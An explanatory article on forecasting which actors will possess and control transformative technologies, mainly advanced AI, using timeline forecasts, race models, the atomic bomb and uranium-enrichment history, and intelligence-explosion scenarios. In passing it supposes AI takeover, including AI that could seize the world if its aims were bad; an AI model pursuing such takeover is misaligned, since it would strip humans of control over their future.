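# Forecasting who will control transformative technologies

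## What it means to forecast who will control a technology

Forecasting who will control a technology means estimating how likely a particular company, government or other actor is to decide how people can use it. American officials in the 1940s tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and researchers and governments now try to predict who will lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

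The question "Who will build the first transformative AI?" has at least five readings. The person asking may want to know who will build a working system first, which is the subject of the Metaculus crowd-forecasting question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). Or they may want to know who will first use it at scale, who will be its only holder, who will still hold it decades later, or who will be able to give the holder orders.

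These readings have different answers for the atomic bomb. The United States had first possession, in 1945, and sole possession until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It has also had lasting possession, since it still has nuclear weapons, but so do eight other states. A forecaster who predicted "the United States" in 1940 would have been right about first possession but wrong about sole possession for any date after 1949. The scientists at Los Alamos who built the bomb did not have the authority to order its use.

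The first country to build a technology may also not be the first to use it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five AI races between the United States and China. Only one is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive work. Others are to get AI into the armed forces, the economy and the infrastructure of third countries. They give the United States a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a shakier position in the other races, so it could reach AGI first and still lose the wider contest.

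A transformative technology is one whose effects on the economy, military power or ways of life would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The funder Open Philanthropy popularised this benchmark for AI, with the agricultural revolution as an alternative. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers take the term to mean something much smaller. The industrial revolution brought a larger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars on six measures of human well-being and empowerment that Muehlhauser charted across recorded history.

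The bar for calling AI transformative is high and vague. Proposed examples include AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious how such advances would amount to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. One company might well build AI that meets the first description while another builds AI that meets the second. A forecaster therefore has to state a capability threshold for "first" to mean anything, and the arrival date is the date someone first crosses it.

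### Possession and control

A possessor is an actor that has a working version of the technology and can use it. It may be a company, a state, a coalition, an open community or an individual. Control is the ability to decide how the technology is used, or to restrict or stop its use, whoever possesses it. One actor often has both, but events in June 2026 left possession and control fairly clearly with different actors.

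On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the American AI company Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were among the most capable AI models at the time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, even to foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order, but the company obeyed it, and the only way it could find to do so was to switch both models off for every customer. By 1 July the US government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

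Anthropic possessed both models throughout. The government did not need a copy of either, because its legal power over a company on its own territory was enough. But the episode is evidence about only part of control, since an order to withhold a model is narrower than an order to build one or to use it in a way the company objects to. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations treats it as still open whether firms or the state should govern AI in the United States, but sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. If that is right, a forecast that an American company will possess a technology implies something quite different about who will control it than a forecast that a Chinese company will.

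The same order hit firms that rent AI, which send their requests to a model running on the supplier's computers. These firms cannot alter the model, and they have nothing left to run if the supplier closes the connection. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) describes how European businesses discovered that a foreign government could cut them off with no warning and no appeal. They could use the technology but did not possess it, and they controlled only their own use while it lasted. A firm that runs an open-weight model is better placed because the developer has published the model's trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model, and nobody can switch off the copies remotely. The number of users a technology has is therefore a poor guide to how many possessors it has.

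### What a forecaster has to estimate

A forecast of first possession has three main uncertainties: the arrival date, the production pathway and the type of possessor. The date matters because the candidates change over time. Companies fail, governments change their priorities, and an actor with no programme today may have a large one in twenty years. A production pathway is a route to the technology, with its own needs for money, materials, skills and facilities. Many more actors can take the first route that works if it requires a clever idea and ordinary equipment than if it requires a huge industrial plant. The date and pathway affect which type of actor gets the technology first but don't determine it, since two actors with the same means may choose differently.

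Once somebody has the technology, two more things are uncertain. One is the length of their lead, which is the time until another actor reaches the same capability. The other is whether possessing the technology will give them control over it.

Ordinary technology forecasting covers only part of this. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council study for the US National Academies, defines it as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion of a useful machine, material, technique or process. The definition doesn't include who will possess the technology, though the study mentions guessing a competitor's technical capabilities as one use of such forecasts. Standard methods include extending past trends and the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the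 group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Both methods suit questions about dates and performance, and someone forecasting who will possess a technology can use them for those questions.

Research on business strategy divides up the uncertainty in another way. Kapoor and Klueter (2021), in *Unbundling and Managing Uncertainty Surrounding Emerging Technologies*, distinguish five sources:

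- the focal technology itself, meaning how well it will perform and how much time and effort that will take;
- the application, since the best use of a new technology is often unclear at the start;
- the users, who may adopt it quickly, slowly or hardly at all;
- the ecosystem of suppliers, makers of complementary products and regulators, any of whom can become a bottleneck;
- the business model, that is, how a firm will earn money from it.

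These sources of uncertainty interact in ways that Kapoor and Klueter call pooled, sequential or reciprocal. Roughly, the uncertainties may simply add up, one may have to be resolved before another can be, or each may depend on the other. One of their examples is self-driving cars, for which estimates of the time to commercial use range from under three years to several decades. The breakdown is useful for forecasting who will possess a technology, because uncertainty about the focal technology makes its arrival date uncertain, and the ecosystem helps determine which pathways are open to which actors. But Kapoor and Klueter write for a firm that wants to know whether and when a technology will create value, and their five unknowns don't include which actor will end up holding it.

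### The formula

A forecaster can combine the three main uncertainties using conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose there is a 20% chance of snow tomorrow, and your train has a 50% chance of running late if it snows and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The 50% and 10% are conditional probabilities. To find the overall chance of a late train, the forecaster multiplies each by the chance of the corresponding weather and adds the results: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

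A forecast of possession has the same structure, with dates and pathways in place of the weather:

P(A) = Σₜ Σₖ P(t) × P(k | t) × P(A | t, k)

The probability that actor A possesses the technology first equals the product of three probabilities, summed over all arrival dates and pathways.

- P(t) is the probability that the technology arrives in period t, for example between 2030 and 2035.
- P(k | t) is the probability that pathway k is the first to succeed, given arrival in that period. The upright bar stands for "given".
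- P(A | t, k) is the probability that A gets there first, given arrival in that period and by that pathway.

The product of the three probabilities is the chance that the technology arrives in a particular period, by a particular route, and under A's control. Σ means that we add these products across all periods and routes, which gives the total probability that A controls the technology.

The total is correct only if the cases cover every possibility without overlapping. The periods must cover the whole future and include "never", a case in which no actor gains anything. The pathways must include "other", for routes nobody has thought of yet. The actors must not overlap either, so a forecast should not count a company working under a government contract as both a company and a state.

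A forecaster may estimate the terms in any order, provided that each estimate is conditional on the ones before it. The formula starts with the date and ends with the actor, but the actor can also affect the date. A government that decides to spend heavily, for example, can bring the arrival date forward, which is a reciprocal link in Kapoor and Klueter's sense. Estimating the three terms separately and then multiplying them would wrongly treat the odds for a state project as the same in every decade and on every pathway.

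The formula covers only first possession. Lasting possession and control need further terms, such as the probability that A stays ahead for ten years given how it got there, or the probability that a government can direct A given what A is and where it operates. Separating these terms helps people find where they disagree, though it adds no facts about the world. For example, two forecasters may both give companies a 70% chance, one because they expect the technology to arrive early and the other because they expect states to lose interest. The same news should then move their forecasts in different directions.

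### Why people ask, and whether the answer matters

The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions, and here the decisions are largely about institutions. If a company will probably be first, its charter, its board and the law that binds it deserve attention now. For a state, the legislature and the military chain of command matter more, and for a coalition, the terms of the agreement between its members.

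People who study the long-term future have a further reason to ask who will control a technology, because the first holder's aims may shape what comes after. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced technology could make this influence last by removing the causes of constant change in history. Such change is the usual reason given for expecting the influence to fade, and it happens partly because rulers die and cannot fix their successors' values. After AGI, a dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, store copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later systems still keep to it. The essay gives a rough estimate, based on personal judgement, that the variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century, in expectation, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.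 The argument assumes that AGI arrives and that developers can make it keep to a goal.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) links the power a technology gives to the type of actor that controls it. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, their capabilities could rise rapidly in an intelligence explosion. A large enough explosion could give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals, and the project might then become a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. The note tentatively concludes that this scenario strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments from the outset. It also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which progress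 hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

If a transformative technology spreads as most others have, it may hardly matter who gets it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes this case with electricity, cars and computers. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The essay argues that nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI. It makes an exception for runaway self-improvement. A Lowy Institute article questions whether the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence even if it got there first, since it could not keep one on the bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner gains no decisive strategic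 advantage, because the winner then cannot dominate the others, who may catch up in time.

Disagreements over who will control a technology are mostly about whether early leads shrink or grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leading and a following economic bloc that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and their hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some leads fade and others compound into extreme dominance. Leads can compound without an intelligence explosion, because wide deployment can generate learning that improves the AI, and the income can pay for hardware that the follower cannot match. Several of the model's inputs are guesses, and it assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, so the simulations show that lasting dominance is possible but not how likely it is.

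The comparison with electricity is also weak because developed countries can generate their own, so possession spread along with use. By contrast, Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers in June 2026, and all of them lost access to its two best models because of a single letter to the company. Beliefs about the first holder also have effects, whether or not they are true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear that a rival will turn its lead into a decisive advantage could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners on safety.

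## How the arrival date changes who is in a position to lead

The candidates change over time, so uncertainty about when a technology will arrive creates uncertainty about who will possess it. Elections and successions add to this uncertainty by changing who runs the governments that could fund, regulate or take over a programme. A forecaster who is sure the technology will arrive next year can consider mostly today's candidates, but one who thinks it could arrive at any time in the next thirty years has to give some probability to actors that are weak today or don't exist yet.

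### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). People in the field use "timelines" to mean the time left until AI has transformative effects. He thinks nobody should hold a narrow forecast of that time, because well-informed people disagree by decades and most are very unsure themselves. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead.

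Ord also divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the technology arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms together. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. The term in which the technology arrives matters for who controls it as well as who possesses it, given how easily the US government made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026.

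The two distributions use different thresholds. Kokotajlo's is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could plausibly reach Kokotajlo's threshold some time before Ord's, so the eight-year gap between their medians comes partly from disagreement about the future and partly from their different thresholds.

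Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president as now, and the main AI companies and technologies would be much the same. In that case, Ord bets that one of today's companies recklessly sets off a process in which AI improves itself.

By 2035 the United States will be two presidential elections further on. Ord mentions several other things that could have changed:

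- a financial bubble may have burst and ruined the companies that had borrowed and spent the most to get ahead;
- China may have overtaken the West in chips, since US export controls would have given it 13 years and a strong motive to build its own industry;
- China may have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips;
- unemployment may be above 10% because of AI, and public anger could make strict regulation possible.

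Ord gives no probabilities for these scenarios. The two chip scenarios would favour China, and the burst bubble would favour whichever companies had been cautious, so the comparison is more useful for doubting that today's leaders will stay ahead than for predicting who will replace them. Its best support is that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, existed nine years before Ord wrote.

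### How far date forecasts move

The forecast that Ord divided up by presidential term is already out of date. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would reach the same threshold before 2028. Even the bottom of that range is above the 28% that Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update, had given to the whole current presidential term, which includes all of 2028. The group also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

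The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

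In the earlier August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They had better methods and more evidence than before, but still had to revise their dates sharply by November.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median date for AGI from roughly 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2018 and early 2020 figures are reconstructed from what he said at the time about the chances by 2040. By January 2026 his median had moved later, to December 2030. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 in January 2026. In April 2026,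 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters put the date later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a probability of a little under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than forecasters had extrapolated, and the gap is growing. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the LEAP panel of experts and practised forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work,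 for no more than five times what a person costs.

Recent forecasting results give some reason to discount later forecasts of AGI's arrival. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But forecasting the next 18 months of progress is easier than predicting when AGI will arrive, and success at one may not carry over to the other.

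Crowd forecasts are no steadier than individual ones. Metaculus's question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has been open since August 2020, and its wording was the same for every forecast in the table below. According to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, a single system must pass several tests to count, including a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The "middle half" in the table is the period the crowd gives a 50% chance, with 25% for earlier dates and 25% for later ones.

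| Reading | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1,421 forecasters | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 |
| Metaculus, 1,499 forecasters | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Metaculus, 1,741 forecasters | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
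| Metaculus, summer 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The last change moved the median more than two years earlier in a few months at most, from just after the inauguration of January 2033 to the middle of the previous presidential term. Yet the new median is close to one that the crowd had given some years before and then abandoned. The median for the easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, once moved much further, from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder.

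Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence comes in, so these revisions are not mistakes in themselves. But they suggest that a forecast of who will possess AI shouldn't rest on a median date. The middle half of the newest Metaculus forecast still covers eight and a half years, long enough for two or three changes of president.

### A race with constant rates

Economists have a model of patent races that shows when the arrival date affects the outcome. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes the model and names Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) as the classic versions. Several firms are trying to make the same discovery, and each succeeds at a constant rate. At a rate of 0.20 per year, a firm's chance of success in any short period, such as a week, is 0.20 times the length of that period in years, and a firm working alone would wait five years on average. In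 the classic versions, each firm sets its rate by choosing how much to invest at the start, with diminishing returns to larger investments.

Call the rate of actor i rᵢ, and the sum of all the rates R. The chance that actor i has not succeeded by time t is e^(−rᵢt). If the actors work independently, the chance that none of them has succeeded is the product of these terms, e^(−Rt). The chance that the race is still open at time t and that actor i wins it in the next short interval is therefore rᵢ × e^(−Rt) times the length of the interval. For somebody to win it in that interval, whoever it is, the chance is R × e^(−Rt) times the same length. Dividing the first by the second leaves

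P(i is first) = rᵢ / R

Suppose four actors have rates of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 per year. The rates add up to 0.40, so the leader has a 0.20/0.40 = 50% chance of being first, and the average wait is 1/0.40 = 2.5 years.

With constant rates, each contender's chance of winning does not depend on the time t at which the race ends. The leader's chance is 50% whether the race ends next month or in twenty years. The term P(A | t, k) in the formula for first possession therefore has the same value in every period, and two people who disagree about the date can still agree about who will win.

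Now suppose that the second actor's rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30 after year 5, perhaps because it is a government that starts a crash programme. Such a programme isn't far-fetched, since Metaculus forecasters gave a median start date of February 2028 for a Manhattan- or Apollo-scale project to build AGI, with an interquartile range of July 2026 to July 2033. The rates add up to 0.60 from year 5.

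| Actor | First, if arrival is before year 5 | First, if arrival is after year 5 | First overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (0.20) | 50% | 33% | 48% |
| Second actor (0.10, then 0.30) | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| Third actor (0.05) | 12.5% | 8% | 12% |
| Fourth actor (0.05) | 12.5% | 8% | 12% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the chances of early and late arrival. The chance that nobody has succeeded by year 5 is e^(−0.40 × 5), or about 14%. The leader's overall chance is therefore 0.86 × 50% + 0.14 × 33%, or about 48%.

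In year 5 the second actor triples its rate and becomes the favourite if the race is still going, but this lowers the leader's overall chance by only two percentage points because the race will probably be over by then. If every rate were a tenth as large, the average wait would be 25 years and the chance of arrival within five years would be 18%, close to the one in five that Ord gives for transformative AI. The same tripling in year 5 would then cut the leader's overall chance to 36%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about who is ahead, by how much, and what will change in year 5, and still give the leader quite different odds because they expect different arrival dates.

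*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI companies using arrival dates instead of rates. A company's chance of winning depends only on the gaps between its arrival date and its rivals', so it doesn't change if every company arrives a month earlier. A company that arrives one year before two rivals, who arrive together, wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three arrive together. By the same formula, a two-year lead would give it about a 75% chance. Winning in this model means commercial success, which the first company to arrive can still miss, so the 55% isn't the probability of getting the technology first.

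### What constant rates leave out

Constant rates also mean that past work does not improve a firm's chance of success. A firm that has spent ten years on the problem is as likely to succeed tomorrow as a firm that started this morning with the same rate. Doraszelski (2003) points out that such models cannot capture the value of accumulated knowledge, whatever numbers go into them. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* goes further, arguing that this is not a race at all because no firm can ever pull ahead. Later models divide the work into stages, so a firm that has completed the first stage is closer to the end. The leader's chance then depends on its past work as well as its current effort.

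The model also assumes that the actors succeed independently, when in practice they read the same papers and hire the same people. A shared breakthrough can bring the date forward with or without changing the odds. If it doubles all four rates in the example, the average wait falls to 15 months and the leader still has a 50% chance. If it instead adds 0.10 to each rate, the average wait is the same, but the leader's chance falls to 37.5% because the weaker actors gain proportionally more. A forecaster therefore needs to know who can use a breakthrough as well as how much it brings the date forward.

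Shared knowledge also makes near-ties more likely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both made patent filings for the telephone on 14 February 1876, in what Thompson and Kuhn call perhaps the most famous patent race. In the four-actor example, the chance that one of the other three succeeds within a day of the leader is about 1 in 1,800. The telephone case shows how little time may separate the possessor from the runner-up, but it doesn't show that ties are common, because people remember it partly for the striking coincidence.

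So far the example has treated the rates as known. In practice nobody knows them, so the arrival date is evidence about who will win even if the rates never change. Suppose the leader's approach is equally likely to work, giving it a rate of 0.40, or to fail, giving it a rate of zero. Its rivals have a combined rate of 0.20. At the start, the leader has a one-in-three chance of being first. If five years pass without anyone succeeding, the chance that its approach works falls from 50% to 12%, and its chance of being first falls to 8%. These chances fall even though the leader's work hasn't changed, because the lack of success is evidence that its approach doesn't work.

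A rival's progress can also be evidence of how hard a technology is to develop. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes Choi's earlier model of a two-stage race in which no firm knows how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes that stage, the others learn that it was probably easier than they had feared. They then raise their estimates of their own chances, which gives the leader a reason not to disclose its success.

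Rivals also respond to one another. Reinganum argued that a firm will revise its research spending during the race if a competitor could beat it at any moment, and that a reasonable model must allow for this. In the multistage models that the 2016 paper reviews, firms are most willing to increase their effort when they are close together. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower that cannot jump ahead gives up, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A small lead can therefore intensify competition or end it, depending on whether the follower can overtake.

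AI can speed up the work of building AI, which is another reason for rates to change. METR's estimate for Anthropic is fairly direct evidence that a leading developer's rate isn't constant. If the leader's rate in the example doubled from 0.20 to 0.40 and the others stayed the same, its chance of being first would rise from 50% to 67%. A later date would then favour the leader, the opposite of what happened when the second actor sped up. But rivals may be getting a similar boost from their own AI, and if all the rates double together, the odds don't change. METR measured only one company, so we can't tell from its estimate whether rivals are speeding up as much.

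### Developers that do not exist yet

The example has a fixed list of four actors, whereas a real list grows and shrinks. There seems to be no year-by-year record of which AI developer has led since 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, but records of which developers were near the front are easier to find. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* reproduces an April 2023 list of four frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so a forecaster who had listed every AI developer in 2012 would have missed two of these four.

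The list soon grew longer. Metaculus's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (2023) opened in May 2023 and resolved as "yes" that September. Metaculus's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023) opened the same month and resolved as "yes" in May 2024. In the autumn of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected there to be five or six frontier labs at the end of that year.

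These questions are about membership of the leading group, which can stay the same while the leader changes many times, so they probably understate how often the leader changes. They are also evidence that incumbents can last, since Microsoft and Google were already very large companies in 2012 and both were on the list eleven years later.

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers only labs that become leading ones within two years of their founding. A crowd of 41 forecasters gave a 50% chance to none or one such lab, 33% to two or three, 12% to four or five, and the remainder to more, so the chance of at least two before 2030 was about even. The odds had hardly changed since an earlier reading with 24 forecasters. The crowd is small, and "leading" can be defined loosely. One definition that forecasters use includes any lab that has carried out a training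 run at least a hundredth the size of the largest so far.

Past turnover is an uncertain guide to future turnover. Ord's median date of 2038 is twelve years away, about as long as it took half of the 2023 list to form. But the field was small in 2012, and a new company could reach the front without spending billions on computers. That is much harder now, which is a reason to expect less turnover. However, a burst bubble of the kind Ord describes would hurt the biggest spenders most and leave room for others.

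The four-actor example illustrates how much this uncertainty matters if newcomers enter after year 5 with a combined rate equal to that of the four existing actors. At the original rates, which give an average wait of 2.5 years, the newcomers have only a 7% chance of being first, and a forecaster loses little by ignoring them. If every rate is a tenth as large, including the newcomers', the newcomers have a 41% chance and the present leader has a 30% chance.

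## How the production pathway decides who can build the technology

Newcomers can join a race only if they can get what it takes to build the technology, and that varies enormously between production pathways. A forecaster can use this to draw up a list of candidates in four steps:

1. List the routes by which somebody might build the technology, with an entry for routes nobody has thought of yet.
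2. List what each route needs in money, materials, skills, facilities and time.
3. Find out who has those inputs, or could get them before the technology is likely to arrive.
4. Read off the candidate possessors, meaning every actor that can get all the inputs for at least one route.

An actor that lacks any one of the inputs a production route requires can't take that route, however strong it is in everything else, but it may still have everything it needs for another. For example, a country with huge power stations and few skilled engineers might be able to build an enormous plant of simple design but not a small, intricate one.

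People often go wrong at step 1 because they consider only one route. Branwen (2014), in *Technology Forecasting*, describes critics who treat a technology as a chain of steps, find one step that looks too hard, and conclude that nobody will ever build it. That is a fair criticism of a particular design, but a technology can be built if any design works. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both paid for several methods at once because each method looked doubtful and only one had to succeed.

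Suppose there are five independent routes to a technology, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Ruling out one route lowers the chance only to 59%. These figures depend heavily on the routes being independent. If all five need the same unproven material, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be close to 20%.

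Branwen accepts that some obstacles block every route to a technology, such as a law of physics or an unavoidable step. Branwen compares two ways of producing highly optimised human genomes. Repeated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. Synthesising a genome from scratch can use any of several competing methods, so Branwen bet on synthesis even though embryo selection had a considerable head start.

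The essay is about whether a technology will arrive, but its reasoning also applies to who will possess it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a route that only large states can afford, 30% to one that large companies can also afford, and 10% to one open to small teams. New research then shows that the most expensive route can't work. If the relative odds of the other two stay the same, they rise to 75% and 25%. The technology will probably arrive later, and may never arrive, but if it does, it is now more likely to come by a route open to small teams. Forecasters who rule out one route therefore learn little about who may succeed by another, and their list of serious candidates can even grow.

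### Uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment is the best-documented case of a new production route changing who could build a technology. The United States built a gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. According to the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), the plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, had 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Anyone who applied the four steps to that plant in 1946 would have listed only a few large industrial states.

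By the 1960s, the gas centrifuge offered another route. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp put the cost at as little as $20 million in 2014.

Kemp (2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Studies once kept secret by the American and British governments support this conclusion. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today.

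Forecasts based on the Manhattan Project's wartime plant misjudged which countries could follow because they assumed that later countries would have to spend as much as the first. The project was rushed and had almost unlimited money, and its leaders did not know which method would work, so its spending was a poor guide to the minimum a later country would need. Ordinary industry also improved. The necessary engineering and manufacturing tools were state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States designed its policies against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that this technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as general technology overtook those requirements. A list of countries that could build a technology can therefore go out of date even if nobody discovers a new way to build it.

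Some states still failed, in Libya's case and possibly Iraq's seemingly because their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions could not run a research programme. The ability to organise research therefore belongs in step 2 with money and materials, although outsiders will find it much harder to measure. These institutional weaknesses are also a reason not to dismiss export controls altogether, because Kemp accepts that technical barriers can make them worse.

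But a state that can build nuclear weapons may not want them. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and never built a bomb, and Kemp says that most countries with the capability haven't built one either. Many seem content to know that they could if they ever needed to. They value good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb, particularly if nobody is threatening them, and the international norm against nuclear weapons also discourages them from building one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could make them, and forecasters who treated capability as intent predicted too many nuclear powers.

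Step 4 therefore produces a list of actors that could build the technology. To turn this list into probabilities of possession, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each actor is to try. That estimate can change quickly, because a government with the skills can change its mind much faster than one without them can acquire them. Kemp recommends that policy pay more attention to motives, such as security threats and the wish for status.

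### AI that improves AI

Diffusion and centrifuges are alternatives, so a country needs only one of them. The routes to much more capable AI can build on one another. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- In the software loop, AI does the work of AI researchers and finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model.
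- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which design chips, manufacture them and make the machines for manufacturing them. The result is better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. The result is more chips.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it to get training data. Chip research is harder to automate because its experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside AI companies. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

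An intelligence explosion might need only better software, better software and chips, or all three loops. The table shows how each possibility affects who gains power. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for improvements in software, so it doubles when a program needs half as many calculations for the same result.

| Loops needed | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute | Who gains power |
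|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
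| All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | About 10²³ times | Many parts of industry, including mining, construction and energy, with China and the Gulf states more likely to be heavily involved |

Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, software improvements alone could produce about four such jumps. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough.

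Power is most concentrated in a software explosion because the leader doesn't need to buy anything new. Whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve fastest, and power could end up with one country or even one company. Once progress depends on new chips, the firms that make them can bargain or refuse to sell. If it depends on building factories and power stations quickly, the advantage shifts to countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. Davidson and colleagues think this might favour authoritarian states, which may also be able to invest a higher share of national income.

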